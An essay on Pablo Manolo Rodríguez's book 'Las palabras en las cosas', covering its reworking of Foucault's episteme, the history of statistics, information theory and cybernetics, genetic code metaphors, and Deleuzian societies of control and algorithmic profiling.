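# Pablo Manolo Rodríguez's "Las palabras en las cosas" (2019): argument, structure and reception

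## The book, its author and its starting point in Foucault

*Las palabras en las cosas* ("Words in Things") is a book by the Argentine communication scholar Pablo Manolo Rodríguez about the rise of information as an idea. Rodríguez argues that since the mid-twentieth century scientists in fields as far apart as genetics and sociology have come to describe what they study in terms of information, and that how power is exercised and how people become subjects have changed along with the sciences. He models his argument on the work of Michel Foucault (1926–1984), the French philosopher and historian who argued that the figure of "man" played a comparable role in nineteenth-century thought.

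The Buenos Aires publisher Cactus released the book in 2019 with the subtitle *Saber, poder y subjetivación entre algoritmos y biomoléculas* ("Knowledge, Power and Subjectivation between Algorithms and Biomolecules"). Ferrari (2020), in a review with the same title as the book, gives its length as 512 pages and its ISBN as 9789873831362. "Subjectivation" means the process by which people become subjects of a certain kind, partly under pressure from others and partly through work on themselves.

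### From a student's hunch to a book

Rodríguez, born in Buenos Aires in 1972, also signs as Pablo Esteban Rodríguez. He told Osorio and Polo in *Interrogar el espíritu técnico del mundo* (2021) that the idea for the book came to him in 1994, when he was studying communication at the University of Buenos Aires. He read a text on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and then one by Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who named the field in the 1940s. Few such texts were available, and he had no email or computer at home. He sensed that cybernetics was "a very strong discourse", but as an undergraduate he did not know what to do with that intuition.

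He wrote his first-degree thesis on cybernetics anyway and graduated in 1998. By then he was working at the newspaper *Página/12*, where he was a reporter and editor until 2003, according to the Universidad de Buenos Aires' *Curriculum Vitae* (2015). Around 2002 he went to France to study with Lucien Sfez, who had developed a political theory of cybernetics. He took a master's degree at Paris I in 2004, though the academic level did not impress him much. Back in Buenos Aires he taught in the university's seminar on computing and society (*Informática y Sociedad*), which was largely about the philosophy of technology, and moved his doctoral research in that direction. He defended the thesis in 2009 and estimates that about half of the book comes from it.

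The other half probably grew out of his work in the ten years between. His curriculum vitae lists an article on surveillance in social networks and projects he directed on medicalisation in Argentina and on the country's biobanks (stores of human tissue and genetic material). All of these subjects reappear in the last three chapters. Pirrotta, Lerman and Batyk (2025) record in *Se naturalizó que los Estados y las corporaciones recopilen datos* that he also published a short *Historia de la información* in 2012 and translated Sfez, Foucault and the philosopher Gilbert Simondon. He works for CONICET, Argentina's national research council, whose staff profile, *Rodriguez, Pablo Esteban*, gives his rank as independent researcher and his speciality as critical studies of digital platforms.

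### Foucault's "man" and its predicted end

Rodríguez's book answers Foucault's *Les mots et les choses* (1966), known in English as *The Order of Things*. Foucault wanted to explain why scholars who study quite different things in the same period so often reason alike. He argued that they share an *episteme*, an underlying arrangement that determines what can count as knowledge in many sciences at once. In an interview with Lorca (2020), Rodríguez described an episteme as a basic code of the culture that makes all the toy soldiers line up in one formation.

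Foucault also uses two related terms. The *historical a priori* is the set of conditions that make certain statements possible in one period and impossible in another. Philosophers since Kant had used "a priori" for conditions that hold for any experience, so the adjective "historical" is deliberately provocative. *Archaeology* is the method for finding such conditions. It describes the rules behind what people said in a period, rather than telling the usual story of great authors and steady progress.

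On Foucault's account, naturalists in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries sorted living things by their visible features, students of wealth looked at money and exchange, and grammarians asked how words stand for thoughts. All of them were ordering representations. Around 1800 this shared approach ended. Biologists took life as their object and broke with natural history, economists took labour and broke with the analysis of wealth, and philologists took language and broke with general grammar.

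"Man" appeared in the gap that these changes opened. The word refers here to a position in knowledge, not to the species. Whoever occupies it lives, works and speaks, and also represents these activities to himself, so he is both the knower and the thing known. Psychology, sociology and the study of myth developed around this double position, alongside biology, economics and philology. People had talked about human beings before 1800, but, as Rodríguez told Lorca, it was new for scientific discourses to define what the human is.

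Foucault closed his book with the thought that if "man" depends on an arrangement of knowledge, a change in that arrangement could erase him, like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea. As Ferrari points out, Foucault said only that "some event" might cause this, one whose possibility could be sensed but whose form nobody yet knew. Ferrari reads *Las palabras en las cosas* as an attempt to identify that event and map its consequences.

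Rodríguez rejects the answer that many readers favoured in the 1960s, which was structuralism, the movement that treated languages, myths and the unconscious as systems of differences with no speaker at the centre. In *Episteme posmoderna y sociedades de control* (2010), an article that contains an early form of the thesis, he observes that Foucault used structural linguistics, ethnology and psychoanalysis as "counter-sciences". They show that the figure of man is historical and could disappear, but they do not put a new arrangement in its place.

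Rodríguez takes his leads for the new arrangement from two remarks Foucault made outside his books. In a lecture in Tunis in 1969, Foucault noted that structural linguistics was converging with information theory. Once linguists treat language as a form of communication rather than a translation of thought, researchers from molecular biology to sociology can look for codes, senders and receivers. In an interview with a Swedish magazine, he was asked about a new historical a priori and replied that nineteenth-century science had tried to explain everything, whereas contemporary culture tries to "say everything", to transcribe every problem into a universal notation. These passing remarks would be weak evidence that Foucault foresaw the information age, but Rodríguez doesn't need to claim that he did, because his argument depends on the history of the sciences.

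In the 1970s, Foucault found archaeology insufficient because it left out the power relations that make an arrangement of knowledge possible. He added *genealogy*, the study of how forms of knowledge and techniques of power arise together. The 2010 article gives an example from his 1978 lectures. Governments had begun to treat their subjects as a population, with birth and death rates to regulate, and Foucault now argued that this concern led scholars from natural history to biology and from the analysis of wealth to economics. He concluded that "man" was nothing other than a figure of population. Rodríguez adopts both methods, and the book's two parts roughly correspond to them.

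### The change in the title

The Spanish title of Foucault's book is *Las palabras y las cosas* ("Words and Things"). Rodríguez replaces *y* ("and") with *en* ("in"). In the modern episteme, words and things were separate, and man connected them by representing the world. Rodríguez holds that man is no longer the only one to connect them. Geneticists speak of a code that cells transcribe and translate, and computers carry out written instructions that nobody needs to read while they run. Rodríguez told Lorca that cybernetics revealed an order of signs "partially independent of the human". Pirrotta and colleagues summarise the book similarly: language has separated from people and spread among machines and molecules.

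The title is bolder than the thesis Rodríguez defends. "I am not saying that biomolecules communicate," he told Osorio and Polo. He claims that scientists describe biomolecules as communicating, and one can accept this while doubting that proteins contain words. The gap between description and object is much narrower for computers, because engineers built machines that actually work by manipulating signs. The "en" ("in") in the title covers both cases, so it helps to keep them apart.

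### Deleuze, Simondon and the corrections to Foucault

Ferrari reports that in the opening pages of the book, Rodríguez calls the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze (1925–1995), a sometime ally of Foucault, Foucault's "best interpreter". Rodríguez owes Deleuze two things. The first is a revision of Foucault's account of life, labour and language. In Deleuze's reading, Foucault thought that only language had broken up as a single object, dividing between literature and linguistics, while life and labour had held together. Deleuze disagreed, arguing that life had scattered and then regrouped in the genetic code, and that labour had regrouped in what he called machines of the third kind. These were cybernetic machines and computers, which came after simple machines such as levers and after engines. Deleuze concluded that outside forces, those of information and silicon, were combining with the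 forces in man, and that the result would no longer be man.

Deleuze called the result the superman, a name he took from Nietzsche. Rodríguez prefers "the machinic", meaning a position in knowledge, as "man" was, rather than a particular device. In the account he gave Osorio and Polo, the human was the point where life, labour and language met. If life can now combine directly with language, as in genetics, and labour with language, as in computing, the three no longer have to meet in a human being.

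Rodríguez's second debt is to a short 1990 text in which Deleuze argued that "societies of control" were replacing the disciplinary societies of the school, the factory and the prison. Rodríguez uses it to connect the sciences to politics.

Simondon (1924–1989), who wrote on technology and on how individuals of every kind come into being, is less prominent in the book. Rodríguez describes him as present "in filigree", like a watermark. He credits Simondon with being the only contemporary of Foucault and Deleuze to give cybernetics and systems theory enough weight to bring them into an archaeology. Simondon accepted that cybernetics broke with nineteenth-century science, but he thought its notion of information was too reductive. This makes him useful to anyone who wants to take the field seriously without accepting all its founders' claims.

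Simondon features less in the book than one might expect, given that Rodríguez helped introduce him to readers of Spanish. Rodríguez explained to Ferreira, Smarieri and colleagues (2022), in *Dados, algoritmos e plataformas*, that his editor had asked him to rely on Foucault. He thinks the editor was right, because someone who proposes to reinterpret part of Foucault's work can hardly take on Simondon too. In the same interview, he said that Simondon helps with the technical question of what information is and Foucault with the political reading, and that it would be difficult to connect them without Deleuze.

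None of this makes Rodríguez a disciple of Foucault. The first two chapters address the question "What do we do with Foucault?", and he described them to Osorio and Polo as a settling of accounts. Foucault had become a fashion in the social sciences, and Rodríguez thought that more exegesis of such an elusive author would not explain why he is interesting, and that one has to sort out which of his ideas can still be used.

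Heredia's (2020) review, also titled *Las palabras en las cosas*, identifies two corrections to Foucault that come out of this sorting. (Heredia is a sympathetic reviewer, having written a prologue with Rodríguez in 2017.) The first is that Rodríguez extends archaeology beyond bodies of knowledge to techniques, instruments of power and practices of government. The second addresses a standing objection to Foucault, that he never properly explained the abrupt breaks between epistemes. Rodríguez connects the epistemes through the history of statistics, which begins as a tool of government, passes through the sciences of the nineteenth century and leads to the mathematical theory of information.

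A history in which the new arrangement is already forming inside the old one assumes continuity, which archaeology as Foucault practised it was meant to do without. Ferrari remarks that Rodríguez notices this tension but does not explore it very far. The tension affects the whole thesis, because finding more of the information age in the statistics of 1830 makes the 1940s look less like the start of a new episteme.

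Rodríguez also corrects Foucault on mathematics. Michou (2023), in *Metamorfosis del triángulo antropológico tras la década de 1970*, recalls that Foucault treated mathematics as a science without a history in Foucault's sense, and therefore as a model for other sciences. Rodríguez uses his early chapters to show that mathematics does have such a history, and that a dispute among mathematicians at the start of the twentieth century opened the way to the theory of computation.

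He calls the resulting arrangement the "postmodern episteme". The label is a little unfortunate, since most readers associate "postmodern" with architecture or relativism, and "informational episteme" describes the content better. He had already used a similar term, "an episteme of information", in the abstract of his 2010 article *¿Tiene sentido hablar de poshumanismo?*.

### The order of the chapters

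The book has an introduction, eleven chapters and an epilogue, according to a third review titled *Las palabras en las cosas* (Ortiz Palacios, 2019). Heredia divides the chapters into groups of three, four and four. The first three set out the general framework, and the engagement with Foucault is in chapters 1 and 2.

The next four chapters each take one guiding notion: information, organisation, communication and system. Chapter 4, on information, covers molecular biology and forecasts of an "information society". The other three cover, in turn, the cognitive sciences; the study of gesture, personal space and face-to-face interaction; and systems sociology and immunology, which close the first part of the book.

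The second part begins with philosophy. Rodríguez returns to Foucault's trio of life, labour and language, and asks whether the machine has taken the place of man and whether we can therefore speak of "posthuman sciences". The last three chapters are political. "De las sociedades de control" covers control through digital systems, "De la biopolítica molecular" covers power over life at the level of genes and cells, and "De lo dividual" covers the "dividual", Deleuze's word for a person handled as separable parts.

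Rodríguez told Osorio and Polo that politics comes last because anyone who wants a different policy on data must first ask what data are. The prevailing definition is older than Google, which adopted and applied it. He thinks a state-owned Google that kept the same definition would change very little.

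## How information came to organise the sciences

Rodríguez begins the history of that definition with statistics, relying on *The Taming of Chance* by the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking. Statistics started as a tool of government. Officials counted births, deaths, crimes and suicides, and found that the totals stayed fairly steady from year to year, although nobody could predict an individual case. In the nineteenth century, physicists and biologists took up the same reasoning. Rodríguez told Osorio and Polo that statistics was then an auxiliary of other sciences and mattered most in the relations between them.

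Thermodynamics, the physics of heat, is a clear case. A physicist cannot follow every molecule in a gas, but can work out how probable each arrangement of molecules is, and so explain why heat passes from hot bodies to cold ones. Heredity is another. Gregor Mendel crossed pea plants, counted the offspring and inferred rules of inheritance from the proportions. Rodríguez says much the same of Darwin, but this is harder to accept because Darwin's books contain very little statistics. Francis Galton and his followers made the study of evolution statistical. This correction dates the change a few decades later but does not seriously weaken the thesis.

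Rodríguez is interested in how statistical signs behave. Officials can track a suicide rate, compare it with other rates and act on it, even though it is not a property of any individual. He told Lorca that statistics is a kind of knowledge in which signs arrange themselves and take on a sense beyond what they represent, which is why he thinks statistics prefigured information.

### Computability and Shannon's measure

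The other line runs through mathematics. David Hilbert, the leading German mathematician of the early twentieth century, wanted to rebuild the subject on axioms and formal rules. He asked whether some mechanical procedure could decide, for any statement, whether it follows from the axioms. To answer him, the British mathematician Alan Turing had to define "mechanical procedure" exactly. In 1936 he described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules, and he proved that no such machine could do what Hilbert wanted. His work gave mathematicians a precise notion of what is computable and the idea of a device that handles signs without understanding them.

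Rodríguez presents information theory as the result of the relation between these two lines. Its founding text is the mathematical theory of communication that Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, published in 1948. Shannon wanted to send messages efficiently over telephone and telegraph lines. An engineer who designs a line does not know which message a customer will choose, so Shannon measured information by that uncertainty:

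H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible message, and the sum runs over all possible messages. With two equally likely messages, H is 1 bit. If one message is certain, H is 0, because the receiver learns nothing from it. In *¿Un nuevo a priori histórico?*, Rubio and Rodríguez (2020) distinguish the uncertainty that H measures, which is desirable because it makes a message worth sending, from the undesirable uncertainty produced by noise on the line. They also point out that Warren Weaver, who wrote the introduction to Shannon's theory, treated the meaning of messages as secondary to the technical problem of transmitting them exactly.

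The concept of information has a clear link to statistical physics, since Shannon's formula has the same form as the one physicists already used for the entropy, or disorder, of a gas. Its link to computability is looser, because Shannon did not need Turing's machine to define the bit. The two lines joined when engineers built electronic computers that store and process binary digits, so "meeting" describes the technology better than the theory.

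### Cybernetics and the four notions

Cybernetics applied these ideas much more widely. Rodríguez told Lorca that historians of science have almost entirely neglected the Macy Conferences, held in the United States between 1946 and 1953. There, Norbert Wiener and a group of neurologists, engineers and anthropologists compared machines with organisms. Their central idea was feedback. A thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off accordingly, and a person reaching for a glass watches their hand and corrects its movement. Wiener treated both as control through information, which he held to be neither matter nor energy.

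Four notions organise Rodríguez's account of what followed. Ferrari reports that he treats them as "governing statements", Foucault's term for the statements from which many others in a discursive formation derive. (A discursive formation is a group of statements, concepts and objects that follow common rules.) In rough terms:

- *Information* is whatever selects one possibility out of several and can pass from one material carrier to another.
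- *Communication* is the passage of information between a sender and a receiver, who need not be human.
- *Organisation* is the arrangement of parts that allows a whole to keep working and, in some cases, to rearrange itself.
- *System* is a whole of this kind considered together with the boundary between it and its surroundings.

A few narrower concepts link the four. Two reviewers, Ferrari and Ortiz Palacios, both list code and teleonomy, but Ferrari adds programme and Ortiz Palacios adds signal. A code is a rule that matches one set of signs to another. Teleonomy is behaviour that looks purposeful although nobody intended it, as when a wound closes. A programme is a series of instructions to carry out under given conditions, and a signal is the physical event that conveys a message, such as a pulse on a wire. The difference between the lists probably matters little, because a computer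 programme needs a code to be written in and signals to run on.

### Heredity as a written message

The thesis is easiest to test in molecular biology, which the book covers in its chapter on information and which Rodríguez (2019) examines in detail in *La semiosis “social” de las biomoléculas*. The comparison between heredity and writing is older than any theory of information. In 1892 Johan Miescher, the Swiss doctor who had isolated the substances later called nucleic acids, wrote to his uncle that the atoms of a large molecule might express hereditary variety as an alphabet of 24 to 30 letters expresses every word in every language.

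The physicist Erwin Schrödinger gave the comparison its modern form in 1943, in the lecture *What Is Life?*. He wanted to know how living things stay ordered when matter generally drifts towards disorder. His answer was an "aperiodic crystal", a solid as stable as an ordinary crystal but without its regular repetition, so that it could hold a complicated pattern. He proposed that chromosomes contain the plan of the whole future organism in a "code-script" and also carry it out. He compared them to a law code and executive power combined, and to an architect's drawing combined with the builder's labour. He also compared the cells of a body to the soldiers of General Montgomery, whose African campaign succeeded, he thought, because every man knew the plan.

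Information in the technical sense plays no part in this. Shannon's theory was five years away, and biologists generally still expected proteins to carry heredity. As a small piece of evidence of how new the word "code" was, Rodríguez notes that the lecture's Spanish translator rendered "code-script" as a key or ciphered text, losing the term that historians of biology later singled out.

In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues published evidence that DNA was the hereditary material. James Watson and Francis Crick described its double helix in 1953. DNA matched Schrödinger's crystal because it is robust and does very little. Crick then formulated what he called the *central dogma* of molecular biology, which held that information goes from DNA to RNA, a related molecule, and from RNA to protein. He wrote, "Once information passes into protein, it cannot get out again."

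A short sequence from the diagram in Rodríguez's article illustrates this. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units called bases, which biologists abbreviate as A, T, C and G. Suppose one stretch reads ATC GTG.

1. In *transcription*, the cell makes an RNA copy, in which the base uracil (U) replaces thymine (T). The result is AUC GUG. (Strictly, the cell builds this copy against the opposite strand of the helix, TAG CAC.)
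2. In *translation*, the cell matches each group of three bases, or *codon*, to an amino acid. AUC corresponds to isoleucine and GUG to valine, so the cell joins these two in a chain: Ile-Val.
3. The finished chain folds into a three-dimensional protein, whose shape largely determines what it can do.

Gene expression fits Shannon's scheme closely, and the communication scholar Thierry Bardini compares them part by part. In his comparison, the DNA sequence is the message at its source, transcription is the encoding, messenger RNA is the signal, translation is the decoding, and mutation is the noise.

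One can also apply Shannon's formula to the sequence, as in this illustration, which does not come from the book. If the four bases are equally likely, each has a probability of ¼, and H = −4 × ¼ × log₂ ¼ = 2 bits. A codon of three independent bases therefore carries 6 bits, which matches the 2⁶ = 64 possible codons.

This measure does not depend on what a codon does. GAG and GTG carry 6 bits each, but replacing GAG with GTG at one particular place in a gene for haemoglobin makes the cell put valine where glutamic acid belongs. A person who inherits two copies of that change has sickle-cell disease. A random string of bases can also carry as many bits as a working gene of the same length. So when biologists say that a gene contains the information for a protein, they mean something that Shannon deliberately left out of his measure.

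The central dogma also did not explain why a cell makes a given protein only at certain times. François Jacob, Jacques Monod and André Lwoff worked on this in the early 1960s with the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which makes lactose-digesting enzymes only when lactose is present. In their explanation, a repressor protein sits on a stretch of DNA called the operator and blocks transcription of the enzyme genes next to it. When lactose enters the cell, a product of it binds to the repressor, which comes off the operator, and the cell starts making the enzymes. When the lactose runs out, the repressor returns to the operator. The operator and the genes it controls form the *lac operon*.

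This is feedback, as in a thermostat, and Jacob and Monod described it in the language of cybernetics. Rodríguez observes that the operon resembles a system of production much more than a text. The code is still necessary, but it is no longer enough to explain what the cell does.

Linguists were nevertheless impressed. Roman Jakobson, a founder of structural linguistics, endorsed the analogy, in which bases were letters, codons were words, and the dictionary had 64 entries. He thought the operon might even correspond to a sentence. Later writers were more doubtful. The linguist Wolfgang Raible objected that nothing in genetics corresponds to a speaker and a hearer. He also questioned whether the genome was a programme, and suggested it might be closer to an encyclopaedia whose articles indicate which other articles to consult, and when.

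By then biologists had begun to manipulate the supposed text. In 1973 they learned to recombine fragments of DNA, and ten years later came the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which makes many copies of a chosen fragment. Rodríguez told Osorio and Polo that biologists had adopted the communication model without much critical scrutiny, and that it took hold because they acquired techniques to show it at work. I think he is right about the history, and that scientists in any field are less likely to question their metaphors when their tools succeed. But recombinant DNA and PCR show that sequences matter and that chemists can cut, join and copy them, which they would show equally well if nobody had ever called a sequence a message.

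Rodríguez counts three discoveries since 1970 against the central dogma's one-way flow of information. Howard Temin and Satoshi Mizutani found an enzyme that makes DNA from RNA. Prions, the proteins behind mad cow disease, pass on their effects without any nucleic acid. Epigenetics, the study of changes in gene activity that don't alter the DNA sequence, has shown how far a cell's surroundings affect which genes it uses. The first two damage the popular version of the dogma more than Crick's own, which only rules out sequence information passing out of protein. Epigenetics is a more serious problem for anyone who pictures DNA as a sender issuing orders, and it leads Rodríguez to propose, cautiously, that biologists replace the telephone line with social discourse as their model.

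### Societies, minds, gestures and immune systems

The book covers the other fields less technically, and Ferrari gives the fullest account of them. Alongside molecular biology, the chapter on information deals with the sociologists who announced a "post-industrial society". They saw an economy of goods giving way to one of services. They also expected Western societies to change in predictable ways, which Rodríguez takes to mean that they thought society could be programmed.

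The chapter on the cognitive sciences centres on the idea of organisation. Early researchers in artificial intelligence treated thinking as running fixed programmes on symbols. The connectionists who challenged them worked with networks of simple units whose connections change with experience, so nobody has to write the rules in advance. Rodríguez sees this as a shift from code and programme towards teleonomy, because the network reorganises itself. His example is still relevant, since today's leading AI systems are connectionist networks.

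Rodríguez calls the sciences of communication the most "humanist" of the group. They include the study of gesture (kinesics) and of personal space (proxemics), and the psychotherapy of Paul Watzlawick, who treated families as systems of interaction. These researchers distrusted the technological determinism common in talk of an information society. Watzlawick's best-known principle is that one cannot not communicate. For example, a passenger who stares at the floor to avoid conversation still tells the others something. Rodríguez extends this principle, arguing to Osorio and Polo that if all behaviour communicates, then someone can record and encode all of it, including behaviour the person never meant as a message. This goes well beyond Watzlawick, who studied people in each other's presence, and Rodríguez acknowledges that the strict meaning is narrower.

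Rodríguez illustrates the concept of system with sociology and immunology. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons asked how the parts of a society help keep its structure intact. His German successor Niklas Luhmann described society as a system of communications, each giving rise to further ones, and placed human beings outside it, in its environment. Immunologists moved in a similar direction, from describing immunity as defence against invaders to describing it as a network that has to distinguish the body from what is foreign to it, and that changes as it does so. Researchers in both fields have to explain how a structure can reorganise itself and remain the same structure. Ferrari notes that this problem already appears in the earlier chapters.

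### One episteme, or one word with several meanings?

By this point, "information" has meant a measure of uncertainty, the specification of a protein, a sector of the economy and whatever a gesture conveys. A critic could reasonably say that these disciplines share little more than a word. Farmers and physicists both use the word "field", but that doesn't show that they share an episteme.

The term "information" was ambiguous from the start. Rubio and Rodríguez recall that at the eighth Macy Conference the British physicist Donald MacKay disputed Shannon's view that one could leave meaning aside. Simondon concluded from the exchange that one must distinguish the signal, which travels, from information, which depends on what the receiver can do with it. Umberto Eco raised a related doubt about genetics. If the genetic code is only a device for describing heredity, it is a cipher that geneticists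 made themselves. If it is a real process in the cell, it consists of chemical actions and reactions, and it is hard to see why anyone should call it a code. Rodríguez is more severe in his later *Da episteme moderna à axiomática das ciências humanas* (2025), where he complains that people talk of information biology, the information society and information technology without knowing what they are talking about.

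He usually replies that he only reports what scientists say about molecules, but this doesn't help much here, because the doubt is whether scientists in different fields are saying the same thing.

A better defence comes from Foucault. Colautti (2024), in *Apropiaciones argentinas de la arqueología foucaultiana*, quotes an interview in which Foucault defined an episteme as the relations between the sciences of a period. One of his examples was biologists borrowing from linguistics to describe genetic messages. On this definition, fields can share an episteme without agreeing on what information is, as long as they borrow concepts from one another and use them.

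Some fields pass this test better than others. Feedback gave Jacob and Monod a mechanism to look for in a bacterium, and the idea of a programme gave the first cognitive scientists a way to model reasoning. In forecasts of a post-industrial society, the same vocabulary may have been little more than a fashionable way to describe office work. The case for a common episteme is therefore strong for biology and the cognitive sciences and weaker for sociology, at least before Luhmann.

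### Precursors and dates

This history also makes Ferrari's objection about continuity look more serious. The difficulty comes from a passage Colautti quotes, in which Rodríguez writes that "another historical a priori" was forming in France, England, Germany and Italy throughout the eighteenth century, and a little before, but that its discourses could not combine until the twentieth. In a footnote he concedes that this would sound strange in a theory where epistemes appear and disappear suddenly. Colautti asks how several historical a prioris can coexist, and whether Rodríguez can then explain how one episteme gives way to the next, which Foucault left unexplained.

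Rodríguez gives part of his explanation in a dispute with the German media theorist Friedrich Kittler. Kittler held that Foucault's method does not work for the period after about 1850, when new media ended the monopoly of writing. Rodríguez replies that the telegraph and the telephone still depended on electric current and on cables that kept becoming obsolete, and that these problems eased only gradually, as physics advanced. In his account, the elements of a new episteme existed but could not yet form one.

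This position is sensible and compatible with a real break, since old materials can enter a new arrangement quite suddenly. But Rodríguez calls the earlier stage an a priori, and a historical a priori is supposed to make certain statements possible. The earlier stage was not doing that, since two centuries passed before it organised any science, and "precursors" would have been the safer word.

The same distinction helps make sense of the varying dates. The bookseller Herder describes a mutation that begins with eighteenth-century statistics, continues through the decryption of messages in the Second World War and consolidates in the middle of the twentieth century. Osorio and Polo place the first traces in the 1930s, the decade of Turing's machine, and the consolidation in the last third of the century. Rodríguez himself gave Lorca the 1940s and 1950s as the dates, and Heredia also places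 the new system of thought after the end of the war. Rodríguez writes in the book's closing pages, which Ortiz Palacios quotes, that words, things, images and humans have been radically different for "almost seventy years", which dates the change to about 1950, counting back from 2019.

Most of these dates are compatible, because some mark the oldest element and others mark when the elements combined. The 1940s and 1950s are the best dates for the beginning of an episteme, since Shannon's theory, the Macy Conferences and the double helix all fall within about ten years.

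The end of the modern episteme is harder to date. In his 2025 article, Rodríguez takes up the Argentine historian Elías Palti's argument that it ended long before Foucault announced its crisis. In Palti's view, the concepts of the field in physics and mutation in biology had already undermined the nineteenth-century habit of explaining things by their historical development. He calls what came next an age of forms. If he is right, cybernetics displaced this third arrangement of knowledge, which stood between the age of man and the age of information.

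## Power and the self when people are treated as data

In the second part of the book, Rodríguez discusses the figure of knowledge that succeeds Foucault's "man". He calls it "the machine" or "the machinic", and he told Osorio and Polo that it depends on life, labour and language combining directly in pairs. Genetics joins life with language, and computing joins labour with language. He gave no example of life combining with labour, but the biotechnology industry fits, because its firms use living cells as means of production.

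In his 2010 article, Rodríguez explains how living matter took over part of man's role. Biologists say that a gene expresses itself or does not, that a lymphocyte (a kind of white blood cell) recognises a foreign substance and orders a reaction or does not, and that a neuron weighs the signals it receives. In doing so, they credit living matter with a power of discernment that the modern episteme reserved for man.

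In a passage of the book that Ortiz Palacios quotes, Rodríguez puts this more boldly, finding "subjectivity without a subject" in lymphocytes and in experiments meant to make machines feel pain. Cyberneticists took the possibility of machine pain seriously. When the French philosopher Ferdinand Alquié remarked at a 1964 colloquium that a machine obviously feels no pain, Norbert Wiener interrupted him to say that this was not certain.

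However, the claim that the machine has replaced "man" is more convincing as an account of what the sciences study than of who studies it, because "man" was both the knower and the object of knowledge. A lymphocyte may recognise an antigen, but immunologists still develop the theory of how it does so. Computers come closer to being knowers, since they can find patterns that nobody was looking for.

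### What makes a science "posthuman"

The "posthuman sciences" in these chapters still study people, but with concepts that apply equally to cells and machines.

In the introduction to their interview, Osorio and Polo list three of them, biology, the cognitive sciences and the sciences of communication, as the successor to Foucault's "trihedron of knowledge". They mistakenly take that trihedron to consist of linguistics, anthropology and psychoanalysis, which are Foucault's "counter-sciences". The trihedron has mathematics and physics on one face, the sciences of life, labour and language on another, and philosophy on the third. The human sciences occupy the space between these faces and borrow from all of them, and Michou accordingly places them between the existing sciences and philosophy.

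Foucault's human sciences were psychology, sociology and the study of literature and myth, so the posthuman sciences ought to be compared with these. Rodríguez did roughly this in 2010. He divided psychology between cognitive science and Watzlawick's therapy of communication, and sociology between theories of post-industrial society, systems theory and the study of face-to-face interaction. But he also included genetics and immunology, which belong to biology, a field Foucault never counted as a human science. Rodríguez could reply that the human sciences lose their separate space once biologists and psychologists share a vocabulary.

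### From discipline to control

Foucault argued that modern institutions such as the school, the barracks, the factory and the prison shaped people by confining them and training their bodies towards a fixed norm. He called this discipline, and in 1978 he told a Japanese magazine that it was in crisis. Deleuze called what follows "societies of control". In his account, people in disciplinary societies were always starting again as they moved from school to barracks to factory, whereas under control they never finish anything, because training and assessment continue throughout life. Deleuze called this continuous adjustment *modulation*, a term he took from Simondon, and contrasted it with a mould, which shapes a thing only once.

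Rodríguez's 2010 article gives the example of psychiatry, where many patients no longer need the asylum because medication allows doctors to keep them under what he calls open-air surveillance. He connects this to the cybernetic sciences through the study of neurons, which made such drugs possible. His case for prisons is weaker. He admits that the link is less direct, and suggests only that reports of "crime genes" encourage people to regard offenders as beyond reform.

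Rodríguez concedes that Deleuze's argument makes large leaps in moving from the new figure of knowledge to the new form of power, but he prefers to treat these leaps as clues. He pursues them in the last three chapters with three concepts. Algorithmic governmentality is a way of steering conduct, molecular biopolitics is power over living matter, and the dividual is what a person becomes when others act on them in either way.

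### How a profile is made and used

Foucault used "governmentality" for ways of guiding people's conduct, which need not involve giving orders. The Belgian scholars Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns added the adjective "algorithmic". As Rodríguez (2025), in *Capitalismo y más allá*, summarises their idea, it means collecting and automatically analysing huge quantities of data in order to model, anticipate and influence what people may do. The main tool is the profile. From what he told Lorca, one can reconstruct how companies make one:

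1. A person edits an account on a social network, choosing what to show. They know they are doing this.
2. Companies add records that the person leaves while doing other things, such as card purchases, the places their phone has been and the pages they have visited.
3. Analysts run data-mining software on the records of a great many people. There is so much material that nobody knows what it contains, so the software searches for correlations without a prior hypothesis and produces profiles that nobody had thought of.
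4. The platform uses the profiles to select search results, advertisements and suggested friends. Whatever the person does next becomes new data.

A profile therefore describes a person only indirectly. In a sentence Michou quotes from the book, Rodríguez calls it a set of traces that "does not concern a specific individual" but expresses relations between individuals. A company can recommend a film by finding people with records similar to the viewer's and seeing what they watched, without having to understand the viewer.

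This also separates data science from nineteenth-century statistics. Officials then calculated averages for a population, whereas platforms use data about the population to produce a result for one user. In his 2025 article, Rodríguez discusses a known weakness of this method, which is that someone's purchases, daily route and favourite series may go together without one causing another. This matters little for a film recommendation, but it matters a good deal when an office uses the same methods to decide on a loan or a welfare benefit.

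### Neither the panopticon nor Big Brother

The panopticon is Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison, with cells arranged in a ring around a central tower. Prisoners can't tell whether a guard is watching, so they behave as if one always were. Foucault made it the model of discipline. The panopticon requires a confined space, a central viewpoint and people who know that someone may be looking. A data profile requires none of these, and it works by suggestion rather than fear of punishment.

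In Foucault's account, discipline taught people to examine their own conscience. Rodríguez describes a newer type of person, *homo communicans*, who partly gives up this inner life and exists by communicating outwardly.

In the interview with Lorca, Rodríguez said that surveillance is now more complete than in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where Big Brother watches in order to exercise power, but that it isn't clear who the watcher is today. People hand over their location because they want to know which bus to take, and they wait for instructions from an application. The systems then produce results that their designers did not foresee, which he found "very disturbing".

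Rodríguez is right that there need not be a villain, but people can still be responsible. An advertising company may be unable to say why its software showed someone a particular advertisement, but it still chose to collect the data and sell the space. Rodríguez acknowledged to Lorca that the owners of servers and platforms can be identified. He gives them more prominence in the 2025 article, where he stresses how much platforms grew because no one regulated them.

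The panopticon has not disappeared either. During the 2020 quarantine, Rodríguez heard his daughter's teacher tell the class to keep their cameras on and their microphones off, and he thought how effective the old technique still was. When he told this story in a postgraduate seminar, a student answered that the students could now see into the teacher's home as well. He took the two reactions as evidence that old and new forms of surveillance overlap and that people must redefine what is private.

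### Power over cells and genes

*Biopolitics* is Foucault's term for the government of life through measures that affect birth rates, disease and life expectancy. He studied it at the level of populations, alongside the discipline of individual bodies. Rodríguez's molecular biopolitics adds the level of genes, cells and tissues. Michou relates this to the British sociologist Nikolas Rose's account of how doctors and biologists came to see life as a set of molecular mechanisms that they could isolate, store and alter.

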